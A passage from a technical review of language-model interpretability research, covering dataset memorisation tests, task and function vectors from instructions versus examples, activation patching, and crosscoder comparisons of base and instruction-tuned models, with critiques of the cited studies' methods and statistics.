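The average ratio ranged from 0.74 for PAMAP2, a dataset of everyday activities, to 0.94 for Capture-24, recorded during people's daily lives. Haresamudram and Shanbhogue found simpler explanations than memorisation for most of these numbers, although they look like strong evidence of it. Many consecutive rows in Capture-24 are identical, so GPT-4 could copy the row above. In PAMAP2 and another dataset, HHAR, most of the correct characters came from regular timestamps, labels and device names.

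The exception was Daphnet, a dataset of recordings from people with Parkinson's disease whose walking suddenly freezes. Its ratio was only 0.81, but GPT-4 reproduced many of the sensor readings themselves. Haresamudram and Shanbhogue conclude that the dataset was probably in GPT-4's training data. The evidence would be stronger with a comparison against a program that repeats the previous row, and a test on similar recordings made after GPT-4's training ended.

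Daphnet's rows include activity labels, so a model that had memorised them could classify a recording by recalling its label. The completion test does not show that any model did this. Some of the best-known studies claiming zero-shot recognition also used Capture-24 and HHAR, for which the test found no clear memorisation. But a model may have seen a dataset that it cannot reproduce, so success on public data remains weak evidence of transfer, a problem that testing on private recordings avoids.

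Newer models have had little such success. *More Features Are Not More Evidence* (Konak, 2026) tested two models on 1,800 five-second accelerometer recordings from three public datasets, without giving them any labelled examples. The models were Claude Sonnet 5 and Jev, which chooses among given options and returns a probability for each. Both received summaries of each recording, such as the average and the dominant frequency on each axis. The table shows each model's best F1 score, averaged over the activities. A random forest, a standard type of classifier, was trained on the same kind of summary from other people's recordings.

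| Dataset | Activities | One answer every time | Jev | Claude Sonnet 5 | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WISDM (watch) | 18 | 0.006 | 0.038 | 0.089 | 0.706 |
| UCI341 (phone) | 6 | 0.048 | 0.118 | 0.238 | 0.890 |
| PAMAP2 (wrist) | 12 | 0.013 | 0.089 | 0.169 | 0.804 |

The random forest's scores show that the summaries contained enough information to recognise most of the activities. Both general models could presumably say what walking is, and they followed the instruction to choose from the list, but they couldn't match the numbers in the summaries to the activity names. Memorised data would have helped them little, because the prompts contained summaries and not the original rows.

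More information sometimes made the answers worse. When Konak raised the number of features in each summary from 20 to 32, Jev labelled all 300 UCI341 recordings and 899 of the 900 WISDM recordings "walking". Adding text that described some of the values as low, moderate or high partly reversed the decline. The text added no new measurements but made the prompt longer and more repetitive, so the experiment doesn't show whether the meaning of the words caused the improvement.

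## Whether instructions and examples produce the same internal representation

A user who wants the capital of Egypt can give an instruction, such as "Map a country to its capital city. Egypt:", or examples, such as "Japan: Tokyo, Chile: Santiago, France: Paris, Egypt:". The two prompts share little besides the word "Egypt", yet a capable model answers "Cairo" to both. If the model has a single concept of the task, both prompts should produce a similar pattern in its activations. Researchers have found patterns for each kind of prompt that cause a model to perform the task, but they disagree about whether the patterns are the same.

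### Copying activations from one run to another

A probe can show that activations contain information about a task, but not that the model uses it. Activation patching can test whether the model does. Researchers run the model on one prompt and save an activation. They then run it on a second prompt, replace the activation at one layer and position with the saved one, and let the run continue. If the answer changes to fit the first prompt, the saved activation contained something that affects the answer.

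Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, patched activations from prompts with examples into prompts without them, using 18 simple tasks. For capitals, they gave the model a few examples followed by a dummy country, such as Peru, and saved the activation at the last token in a middle layer. They then patched it into a run whose prompt contained only "Egypt" and an arrow. They used a dummy because an activation saved from a prompt about Egypt might contain "Cairo". With these patches, which they call task vectors, models kept about 80–90% of the accuracy they had with examples in the prompt, compared with 10–20% without the patches. The patch could also override examples in the prompt. When those examples showed the past tense of verbs but the task vector came from examples of the "-ing" form, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time.

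### Building a function vector

The activation at one position contains much besides the task. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that supply the task information. At the last token, layer l updates the activation h by adding the outputs of its parts:

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + mₗ + Σⱼ aₗⱼ,

where aₗⱼ is the output of head j, and mₗ is the output of the part of the layer that processes each position separately. Because the layer simply adds these outputs, researchers can replace one head's output and leave the others alone.

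The method starts with a set P of prompts that the model completes correctly, such as the list of capitals ending in "Egypt:". The researchers average each head's output at the last token over these prompts:

āₗⱼ = (1/|P|) · Σ aₗⱼ(p).

The prompts end in different countries, so the average mainly keeps what they have in common.

To measure how much each head matters, the researchers shuffle the capitals in a prompt, which gives "Japan: Paris, Chile: Tokyo, France: Santiago, Egypt:". They run the model on this uninformative prompt twice, once normally and once with a single head's output replaced by its average. The causal effect of the head is

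effect = P(Cairo | shuffled prompt, aₗⱼ replaced by āₗⱼ) − P(Cairo | shuffled prompt).

If the replacement raises the probability of "Cairo" from 0.20 to 0.23, the effect is 0.03. A head's score is its average effect over many prompts and tasks. Todd and colleagues kept the heads with the highest scores, from 10 in their smallest model to 100 in their largest. Calling this set A, they added up the heads' averages for the capitals task:

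v = Σ āₗⱼ, summed over the heads in A.

The result is the function vector for capitals. The method uses the same heads for every task, but their averages differ from task to task, so each task has its own vector. In the final step, the researchers give the model a new prompt without examples, such as "Kenya:", and add the vector to the activation at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers:

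hₗ ← hₗ + v.

If the model now answers "Nairobi", the vector has conveyed the task.

Across six tasks, including capitals, function vectors raised the accuracy of Llama 2 70B from 8% to 84% on prompts without examples, counting only questions that the model could answer when given ten proper examples. On shuffled prompts, they raised the accuracy of GPT-J from 39% to 91%. A shuffled prompt already shows the layout and the kind of answer to give, so the vectors seem to convey more than format. Todd and colleagues tested only base models, so some form of task representation exists before instruction tuning.

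### Function vectors from instructions

*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to instructions. The study used about 50 tasks and 12 Llama and OLMo-2 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, including base and tuned versions. A larger model wrote the instructions after seeing examples of each task. For the task of naming a country's capital, the instructions included "Map country names to their capitals" and "Identify the administrative center".

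An instruction has no answers to shuffle, so the researchers needed another kind of uninformative prompt. They used three, each similar to the real instruction in length and in the probability the model assigned to it.

| Replacement for the instruction | Example for the capitals task |
|---|---|
| Random tokens | "ields Plug AD Allman" |
| Text from Wikipedia | "A major German defensive position" |
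| An instruction for another task | "English to German dictionary lookup" |

For each task, they averaged each head's output over 100 successful prompts, 20 for each of the five best instructions. They then scored each head by how much its average output raised the probability of the right answer after the uninformative prompts, and summed the average outputs of the 20 highest-scoring heads.

Adding these instruction vectors to prompts with no instruction or examples raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. The instructions themselves worked much better. The tuned Llama 3.1 8B answered 85% of questions correctly with the five best instructions in the prompt, so the vectors leave out much of an instruction's effect.

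Of the top 20 attention heads for instructions, 7 were also among the top 20 for examples in the 3-billion-parameter models, and 4 were in the 8-billion-parameter models. The overlap was the same in base and tuned versions. Davidson and colleagues conclude that instructions and examples use partly overlapping mechanisms and do not produce a common task representation through function vectors.

The overlap is still far greater than chance would produce. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so two random sets of 20 would share 20 × 20/1,024, or about 0.4 heads on average. The 3-billion-parameter model has 672 heads, so the average would be 0.6. Useful heads tend to be in the middle layers, so the expected overlap is somewhat higher than these averages, but probably not ten times higher.

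Davidson and colleagues also measured how well each set of heads worked with the other kind of prompt. The table gives the effects in the tuned Llama 3.1 8B as percentage-point changes in the probability of the right answer.

| Uninformative prompt | Heads chosen with examples | Heads chosen with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled examples | 1.47 | 0.37 |
| Unrelated text or instruction | 0.19 | 0.67 |

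The instruction heads had about twice as much effect on example prompts (0.37) as the example heads had on instruction prompts (0.19). Davidson and colleagues see this asymmetry as support for the view that learning from examples is more basic to language models than following instructions. But the best heads for each kind of prompt also had a larger effect on example prompts (1.47) than on instruction prompts (0.67). The instruction heads had 25% of the best heads' effect on example prompts, and the example heads had 28% of the best heads' effect on instruction prompts. In the three other models with published figures, these shares were 16–23% for the instruction heads and 33–50% for the example heads, so the example heads had the larger relative effect.

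Another experiment fits their interpretation better. They chose heads using one kind of prompt, then built vectors by averaging those heads' outputs over the other kind. Vectors that used heads chosen with instructions and outputs from example prompts usually lost less accuracy than the reverse combination. Even this result may only mean that examples produce a stronger signal in both sets of heads.

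### Adding two vectors, and moving them to base models

If instructions and examples give the model different information, adding both vectors should work better than adding either one. In three of the four models that Davidson and colleagues studied most closely, it did. However, adding two vectors also changes the activation more than adding one. To check whether size alone could explain the gain, they added the same vector twice, which doubles its strength without adding information. For some models and prompts, this worked about as well as adding both. The doubled vector compared less well with adding both when they chose the best layer for each model, so the two vectors may contain some different information, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

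The researchers also took instruction vectors from tuned models and added them to the corresponding base models. Three base models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo-2 7B) improved substantially and came close to the accuracy that the vectors produced in the tuned models. The smaller Llama 3.2 models gained little or got slightly worse. The three models that improved could evidently do much of the task once the vector was added, which fits the view that pretraining supplies the ability and tuning makes it easier to use.

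In OLMo-2, instruction vectors became more effective after supervised instruction tuning and again after preference tuning, while the final stage of reinforcement learning made little difference. With the five best instructions in the prompt, the base model answered 82% of questions correctly, and the final model answered 84%. Tuning therefore changed how well a single vector could represent an instruction much more than it changed the model's accuracy with these instructions. This comparison somewhat favours the base model, because the researchers picked the five instructions that worked best for each model and task.

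### Different heads with the same content

Two prompts can use different heads and still produce the same representation. For example, an instruction might make one head add the numbers (2, 1) to the activation, while examples make a different head in the same layer add (2, 1). Later layers would receive the same numbers even though the prompts share no heads, so counting shared heads would not detect the match.

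Davidson and colleagues compared the outputs of the heads that both kinds of prompt used. The outputs were generally more similar in later layers, which would make sense if the two kinds of prompt produce a common representation in different ways. The outputs were no more similar in tuned models than in base models.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, first examined the content of each attention head's output. They passed the output through the step that normally turns the last layer's activation into token scores, and read off the ten highest-scoring tokens. In the tuned Llama 3.1 8B, one head in layer 16 gave "cities", "towns" and the Chinese word for "city" after "The capital city of Japan is". It gave much the same words after "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". The head could have copied "city" from the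 first prompt but not from the second, which doesn't contain the word. For a task about products and their makers, the same head gave words such as "companies".

The researchers call such components lexical task heads. Across 17 tasks, instructions and examples shared 73% of these heads on average. Davidson and colleagues found a small overlap, but the two results are compatible because the groups selected heads differently, and Yang and colleagues found that lexical task heads mostly differ from the heads behind function vectors. The criterion for lexical task heads was also lenient, since a head qualified if at least one of its ten tokens was on a prepared list of task words for at least 10% of the prompts.

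Patching gives better evidence that the shared heads matter. Yang and colleagues averaged the heads' outputs from either kind of prompt, strengthened them and patched them into a prompt containing only "Japan:". Both sources had similar effects, recovering 10% to 90% of the model's performance depending on the task. Outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect.

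"City" may describe only the kind of answer, however, not the relation between a country and its capital. A head that produces it would be equally useful for naming a country's largest city. The currency control can't rule this out because currencies aren't cities. A better control would patch in outputs from prompts about largest cities and check whether the model answers "Sydney" or "Canberra" for Australia.

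The results also suggest why small changes in wording can matter so much. Prompts that led to wrong answers activated the shared heads more weakly, and strengthening those heads corrected some of the answers. Examples can also suggest a second task. After "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the model answered "America" instead of "Dodge", because North Korea is both the missile's maker and its country. Sensitivity to wording, such as Farajidizaji and Raina found in their 9-billion-parameter model, doesn't by itself show that a model lacks a common representation of the task, because some wordings may just activate it too weakly.

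### Format inside the function vector

Function vectors differ even between two sets of examples in different formats, so a difference between instructions and examples might not be due to the instructions themselves. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) compared open-ended examples in English, open-ended examples in another language and multiple-choice examples, using seven relations, such as opposites and plurals, and four Llama and Qwen models. For the same relation, function vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly at right angles, which means they had almost nothing in common.

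The researchers then searched for heads whose outputs were similar for prompts that shared a relation, regardless of format. They summed these heads' outputs to make "concept vectors". The top 20 heads for each kind of vector had at most 4 in common in any model.

To compare the vectors, researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B prompts that mixed examples of opposites with translations into French. Given "salty", the model would normally start a French translation. The table shows which token's probability rose the most when they added a vector for opposites.

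| Examples behind the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open-ended, French | "su", +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The token "su" begins "sucré", French for "sweet", and the bracket is how answers began in the multiple-choice examples, so the function vectors had encoded the language or layout of their source as well as the task. The bracket is almost purely a surface pattern. The concept vectors favoured the right English word every time.

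Concept vectors had almost no effect when the prompt contained no examples. They could strengthen the model's tendency to do a task that the prompt already suggested, but they couldn't make it start one. A task concept, as defined here, has to hold across formats and shape the output. In these experiments, the attention heads that were most consistent across formats were mostly not the ones that most influenced the answer. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that concept heads may detect the task while function-vector heads carry it out, or that concept heads may be a backup that the model rarely needs.

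Patching a whole activation suggests that instructions and examples have more in common, perhaps because it copies the contributions of all these heads at once. In *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024) saved activations from text examples and patched them into runs where the question was a picture. On the capitals task, the model Idefics2 answered 61% of questions correctly with the patch, but only 11% with the same text examples in the prompt. Activations from written instructions also worked, and averaging them with activations from examples made a small number of examples more effective. Luo and colleagues conclude that the models share a task representation across formats. Successful transfer shows that the activations are compatible, but it can't establish that they are the same, because two different activations could trigger the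 same task.

### Representations that form just before the answer

All these comparisons depend on where in the prompt researchers look. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) followed task representations through question-and-answer prompts in Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models. They trained probes to tell from a single activation which of 14 tasks the model was doing. After one complete example, the probes were almost always right at every punctuation mark and label tested. They also did well on nine tasks that used the same kinds of words, so vocabulary differences can't fully explain their success.

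By contrast, patching activations from the colon just before the answer into a new run made the model do the task, while activations from the other positions mostly had no effect when patched into the same position. Information about the task was therefore present almost everywhere, but a representation that could make the model do the task appeared mainly when it was about to answer.

These representations were also short-lived. In one test, the model had to give an opposite, a capital and a French translation in a row, so that "upper, Greece, artists" became "lower, Athens, artistes". A task vector from the colon was usually enough for only the first answer. To get the next one, Li and colleagues had to patch in an activation from the comma before it. Across models, that answer was then correct 20–46% of the time, but later answers were almost always wrong. The models seem to form a new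 representation for each part of the task instead of keeping one for the whole task.

Davidson and colleagues took their vectors only from the last token before the answer. Instructions and examples might produce different representations there but similar ones at earlier tokens, or the reverse. The instruction also ends before the question begins, so some of its effect may come from activations at the end of the instruction, which their method doesn't record.

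A single vector can also fail to convey a task the model can do. Li and colleagues found that Gemma 3 models got better at counting the colours or fruits in a list as the prompt included more examples. But even with 32 examples, the task vectors recovered less than half of that accuracy. Counting may need information from several positions or layers at once. The researchers also couldn't get function vectors to work in Gemma 3 at all, although whole-activation task vectors worked there for most simple tasks. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that a common representation may exist that their method didn't find. They tested only simple tasks with short answers, on models with at most 8 billion parameters.

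## What tuning changes inside the model

Instruction tuning could build new representations of tasks or teach a model to use representations it already has. Either change would improve the model's answers, so researchers try to tell them apart by comparing the activations of a base model with those of models tuned from it. Most of their results support the second explanation, but their tools are poor at distinguishing a new representation from an old one that the model uses differently.

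### Activations at the end of the instruction

In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) examined the last token of the instruction, the position that Davidson and colleagues' method leaves out. This token was always a punctuation mark. Its activation depends only on the text up to that point, so it contains nothing about the question that follows. The researchers compared OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters at three stages: before tuning, after supervised instruction tuning, and after preference tuning.

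Their main tasks came in pairs that shared the same questions. For an adjective such as "fast", one instruction was to give the comparative ("faster") and the other was to give an antonym ("slow"). For an animal, one was to name its typical colour and the other was to judge whether it can fly. The model therefore can't identify the task from the word in the question.

The researchers ran a model on the instruction and question together and saved the activation at the end of the instruction. They then ran the model on the question alone, with a filler token in front, and patched the saved activation into the filler's position. They call these saved activations instruction vectors, which, unlike function vectors, are whole activations.

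The main measure was the reciprocal rank of the right answer. This is 1 if the answer is the model's most probable next token, 1/2 if it is second and 1/10 if it is tenth. The table shows the largest average increase from patching one or two layers.

| Task | 1B base | 1B instruction-tuned | 1B preference-tuned | 7B base | 7B instruction-tuned | 7B preference-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
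| Antonym | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Comparative | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Colour | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Can it fly? | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

An increase of 0.17 would result if the right answer moved from far down the list to first place on 17% of the questions. The effects are modest, but they are about as large in the base models as in the tuned ones, and on the flying task the 1B base model did much better. Tuning seems to have changed where the useful information was. For antonyms, the best results involved layer 1 in the 1B base model and layer 3 in both tuned versions.

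The results look different when measured by the right answer's raw score instead of its rank. In the 7B models, the best patch for the flying task raised this score by 0.7 in the base model, 4.1 after instruction tuning and 5.4 after preference tuning. Bigoulaeva and colleagues rely mainly on rank because a large activation can raise the scores of all tokens at once. In the 1B base model, every patch lowered the raw score for antonyms by at least 5.4, but some still improved the answer's rank.

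### Patching two layers at once

Bigoulaeva and colleagues also report that instruction vectors are superadditive, meaning that patching two layers together does more than the two separate effects added up. If f is the improvement from a patch, then

f(layers i and j together) ≥ f(layer i) + f(layer j).

The clearest case is the flying task in the 1B base model, where patching layers 4 and 8 together raised the reciprocal rank by 0.17. Neither layer appears alone among the ten best patches, so neither can have raised it by more than about 0.05. The colour task in the same model is a counterexample, since layers 6 and 7 raised it by 0.11 and 0.10 separately but only 0.14 together. For the two adjective tasks, patching a single layer often worked as well as patching the best pair.

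The paper supports the general claim with t-tests that have extremely small p-values, but these tests appear to contain an error. For each pair of layers, the researchers recorded a 1 or a 0 for whether the inequality held on each of 100 questions. The published statistics match a comparison of the average with 50 instead of 0.5. If the inequality holds on only one question, the average and its standard error are both 0.01, and the test gives (0.01 − 50)/0.01 = −4,999, a value that appears several times in the results. Any average between 0 and 1 is far from 50, so every pair passes, even when the inequality rarely holds.

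The paper's statistics imply that the inequality held on 57% of questions for layers 4 and 8 in the base model. For layers 3 and 7 in the instruction-tuned model, one of the paper's main examples, it held on only 39%. The average effect can still be superadditive if a minority of questions improve a lot.

Measuring by reciprocal rank could also produce superadditivity. Suppose the right answer starts at rank 20, and either patch alone moves it to rank 10, which raises the reciprocal rank from 0.05 to 0.10. If both patches together move it to first place, the increase is 0.95, far more than the two separate increases combined (0.10). This can happen even if each patch adds a fixed amount to the answer's score and the two don't interact. So the results are a good reason to patch several layers at once, but only weak evidence that the layers interact.

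### Base models can already tell the tasks apart

To test whether the vectors depend on the wording of an instruction, the researchers had a language model rephrase each instruction in 200 ways. They trained a linear probe on some of the resulting activations and used it to identify the task from the rest. The probe was more than 98% accurate for every task, in both base and tuned models. Tuning therefore didn't create the information that separates these tasks.

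However, the probe may have relied on vocabulary. Most ways of asking for an antonym contain "antonym" or "opposite", and most ways of asking for a colour contain "colour". A probe that detects traces of these words could identify the task even if the model did not represent what the task requires. A harder test would train the probe on instructions that say "antonym" and test it on ones that say "a word with the reverse meaning". It could also include instructions that use the same words for different tasks, such as "give a word that is not an antonym".

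### Whether tuning teaches the vectors to select circuits

If base models already have these vectors, tuning might change how the rest of the network uses them. Bigoulaeva and colleagues propose that instruction vectors select circuits, which are sets of components that work together on a task. In their account, the early layers process every instruction in much the same way, and the resulting vector determines which later components handle the question. They conclude that base models can form the vectors, but that the vectors select circuits only after instruction tuning.

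They tested this by tracing paths through the network from each input token to the answer. In the simplest version, they followed each attention head only to the token it attended to most. For a given input, they treated every other step as a fixed linear operation, which let them calculate how much each path favoured each possible answer. They kept the paths that placed the right answer among the top 100 tokens and recorded which heads those paths went through.

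More of these paths generally started at the end of the instruction than anywhere else. The flying task was an exception. Its instruction had two sentences, the second of which only asked for "yes" or "no", and most paths started from the full stop after the first. The models seem to have gathered the task information as soon as the instruction was complete enough to use.

To compare tasks, the researchers divided the number of heads active in both tasks by the number active in at least one. If one task uses heads A, B and C and the other uses B, C and D, the overlap is 2/4, or 0.5. The table shows the overlap between the two adjective tasks in the 1B models, for paths that start at the end of the instruction.

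| Tokens followed per head | Layers | Base | Instruction-tuned | Preference-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–2 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 6–9 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 10–15 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0–2 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 6–9 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 10–15 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

The base model also uses similar heads for the two tasks in early layers and more different ones in later layers, so this pattern does not depend on tuning. In layers 6–9, the heads differ more between tasks in the tuned models than in the base model with every version of the method. In layers 10–15, the comparison depends on how many tokens the researchers followed. Tuning may make the two tasks diverge earlier in the network, but these figures don't support the claim that tuning is necessary for circuit selection.

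The method also makes some divergence between the tasks likely, because it keeps only paths that favour the right answer, and the right answers differ. Paths that favour "slow" might go through different late heads from paths that favour "faster" even if the instruction vector played no part in selecting those heads. A direct test would patch the antonym vector into a prompt that asks for a comparative and check whether the antonym heads become active. The head comparison covers only one pair of tasks. Memory limits also restricted all of the path analysis to 1B models, so it's unclear whether larger models behave the same way.

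### Comparing models with a crosscoder

Patching tests one task at a time. A crosscoder compares two models across everything in a large body of text. It extends the sparse autoencoder, which rewrites one model's activations as a few active features, by using a single list of features for both models. Each feature has one value for a given input, but a separate direction in each model:

base activation ≈ Σ fⱼ · dⱼ(base) + a constant

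chat activation ≈ Σ fⱼ · dⱼ(chat) + a constant

Here fⱼ is the value of feature j, and dⱼ is the list of numbers that the feature adds to the activation. Suppose a user writes, "Carrots are a kind of fish. How should I cook them?" and two of the crosscoder's features are active.

| Feature | Value | Direction in base model | Direction in chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 2 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
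| The user has said something false | 3 | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |

Ignoring the constants, the base activation is 2 · (1, 0) = (2, 0), and the chat activation is 2 · (1, 0) + 3 · (0, 1) = (2, 3). The cooking feature belongs to both models, while the other contributes only to the chat model. Researchers measure this with the lengths of the two directions:

Δ = ½ · [1 + (‖d(chat)‖ − ‖d(base)‖) / max(‖d(chat)‖, ‖d(base)‖)].

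Δ is 0.5 for cooking and 1 for the false statement. A feature found only in the base model would have a Δ of 0.

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* and applied it to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. Of a million features, only 4,000 to 5,000 were specific to each model. Nearly all the shared features had closely aligned directions in the two models, so they probably represented the same things before and after tuning. In a few thousand cases, the directions were poorly aligned or even opposed. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that here the tuned model uses an old concept in a new way.

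They describe the work as preliminary and couldn't readily interpret most of the model-specific features. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in a follow-up, *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, that such features tend to be active on many inputs and to mix unrelated meanings.

### How shared features can look new

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that the original training method can make a shared feature look exclusive to the chat model. It does this in two ways, both of which come from the penalty that keeps the number of active features low. For each feature, the penalty is proportional to

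f · (‖d(base)‖ + ‖d(chat)‖).

The penalty can erase a weak feature from one model. Suppose a concept has strength s in a model's activations and the crosscoder represents it with strength c. In a simplified version of the training, the cost is

(s − c)² + μc,

where μ is the weight of the penalty. The cost is lowest at c = s − μ/2, or at 0 if that number is negative. With μ = 0.5, a concept of strength 1 in the chat model gets a strength of 0.75. The same concept with strength 0.2 in the base model gets 0, because 0.2 − 0.25 is negative. Δ is then 1, and the concept looks like a product of tuning although the base model had it all along.

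The crosscoder can also split one shared concept into two features. If a shared feature has value α and a direction of length 1 in each model, its penalty is α · (1 + 1) = 2α. Two separate features, one for each model, have a combined penalty of α · (1 + 0) + α · (0 + 1), which is also 2α. Because the penalties are equal, training may produce a "chat-only" feature and a matching "base-only" feature instead of the shared one.

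Minder and colleagues found both problems when they repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B. The original method labelled 3,176 features as chat-only, but when the researchers calculated how well each feature's chat direction could explain the base model's activations, they found that most of the features were present there too. They also found 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only features with nearly the same direction. In about 60% of these pairs, the two features were active mostly in different contexts, which suggests that both models represent the concept the same way but use it on different occasions.

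To solve this, a new version limits the number of active features directly, keeping only the strongest feature values in each batch of text, about 100 per input on average. Splitting a shared feature into a pair now takes up two places under that limit instead of one, and nothing pushes weak directions to zero. Nearly all the chat-only features from this version passed the check.

### What the chat-only features represent

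Many of the remaining features concern how an assistant should behave. Some respond to false statements by the user, questions about the model's feelings, or certain kinds of request the model should refuse. Others respond to jokes or to a requested answer length. A few are closer to tasks, such as those that respond to instructions to summarise or rewrite a text. These are the best candidates for task representations that tuning created.

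To test whether the features affect behaviour, Minder and colleagues took the base model's activations, added the contributions of selected chat features, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They measured how far the resulting predictions were from the normal chat model's. Near the start of responses, the half of the features with the highest Δ closed 50% of the gap between unmodified base activations and real chat activations, while the other half closed 6%. Using the chat version of every feature, including shared ones, closed 78% of the gap near the start but only 59% over whole responses. The crosscoder therefore misses much of what tuning changed, especially later in an answer.

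About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Copying the chat model's activations at these markers alone worked about as well as adding the best half of the features. Much of what tuning added seems to be the ability to recognise that a conversation is under way and that it is time to answer. This fits Hewitt and colleagues' finding that a model can learn to answer requests by training on responses alone.

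The crosscoder can't show whether tuning created the summarising and rewriting features. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't separate new features from old ones that have become active in different situations. For example, a base model might already represent summarising when it reads an article's abstract, and tuning might make the same representation respond to a request for a summary. The detailed results also come mainly from one layer of a small model.

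### A thin layer over existing abilities

If researchers know exactly what a model could do before tuning, they can check whether the old ability survives. To get models with known abilities, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, compiled simple programs into the weights of a transformer and trained other small transformers on strings from an artificial grammar. They then fine-tuned the models on related tasks.

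In a simplified version of the researchers' example, one compiled model could count how often the letter a appears in a string. They then fine-tuned it to count the letter b. In some of the training data, the number of b's exceeded the number of a's by a fixed amount, such as one. The model could correctly answer three for "abbab" by counting the two a's and adding one. If it had learned this shortcut, it would wrongly answer two for "abbbb", which has one a and four b's.

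In general, the tuned model computes g(f(x)), where f is the ability it had before and g is a small change that tuning adds. Jain and colleagues call g a wrapper. They found that removing a few weights or neurons could make a model return to its old task and lose the new one. Simple probes could still recover the old answers from the tuned model's activations. When a model seemed to have lost an ability, a little training on the original data quickly restored it. They also found support for these results in language models trained on simple children's stories.

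A wrapper can produce either surface alignment or good generalisation, depending on the ability underneath. In the counting example, the wrapper relies on a coincidence in the training data and fails without it. If the model could already recognise the sentiment of a text, a wrapper that turns this ability into a requested label could work on any review. We can't tell which kind of wrapper a model has learned from the size of the change, just as we couldn't tell from the length of a program in the experiments on the superficial alignment hypothesis.

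The finding also applies only when pretraining has supplied a relevant ability. Jain and colleagues chose their tasks so that this was usually the case. Zhang and colleagues' string-rewriting models had no such ability but still learned to apply new rules. Restoring an old ability doesn't prove that tuning added nothing of value, since a model can keep what it had and still learn something new.

### Which layers change most

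*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compares Mistral-7B and four OLMo-2 base models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, before and after supervised instruction tuning, without preference tuning. One of its measures scores whether inputs with similar representations in the base model also have similar representations in the tuned one, with 1 meaning complete agreement. For the 32B model, the score stayed above 0.98 through layer 56 of 64 and fell to about 0.94 in the last layer.

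When the researchers tuned the 13B model on a separate dataset, its attention weights also changed unevenly, about twice as much in the last layer as in the early ones. Because the last layer is closest to the output, this fits the view that tuning mainly affects how the model expresses its answers, although the size of a weight change is a poor guide to its importance.

Training one part of the network at a time gives a different result. Zhao and colleagues divided the layers into five blocks and added LoRA adapters to only some of them. OLMo-2 7B solved 37.5% of GSM8K problems with adapters in only the second block from the bottom, and 28% with adapters in every layer. The 1B model solved 13.5% with adapters in only the last block, and 19% with adapters in every layer. If the model needed only a new output format, one would expect training the last block to be enough.

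The advantage of the middle layers may be smaller than it looks. The best combination of blocks differed between models, and picking the best of several results inflates the gain. The gain was only 3 percentage points on the 32B model. A change in the middle layers can affect every layer after them, so adapters there may work better even if those layers have no special role in representing tasks.

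The researchers also swapped blocks of layers between base and tuned models, which could show directly where tuning has its effects. But the reported differences for the 13B model on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, were only 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points, too small to show which layers matter. MMLU is also a poor test for this purpose because a base model already has most of the knowledge it requires. A test of instructions that contradict a familiar task would probably reveal more.

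### Translating activations into text

Crosscoders produce lists of features that people still have to interpret, but newer tools translate an activation into ordinary language. In one design, researchers insert the activation into the input of a second language model, as if it were a token, and train that model to answer questions about it. They could then ask what task the activation represents, or what kind of answer the first model is about to give.

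Such a tool could help with the cases that probes and crosscoders leave open. Researchers could apply it to the activations at the end of the instruction in a base model and its tuned version. If it described both as "find the opposite of the next word", the base model would probably have the task representation already. If it described the base activation only as "text about antonyms", tuning might have turned a representation of the topic into one of the task. With the foot-rating prompt, the description could show whether the model represents the task as "rate how much this action uses the foot" or as "answer with a single digit".

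A fluent description could still be wrong. The second model might detect a trace of the word "antonym" and fill in the rest, much as a probe might. Its training might also make it better at describing tuned models than base models, so a representation that existed before tuning could look new. Researchers would need to check each description by changing the activation and seeing whether the first model's answers change as the description predicts.

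## Whether one internal signal tracks compliance with instructions

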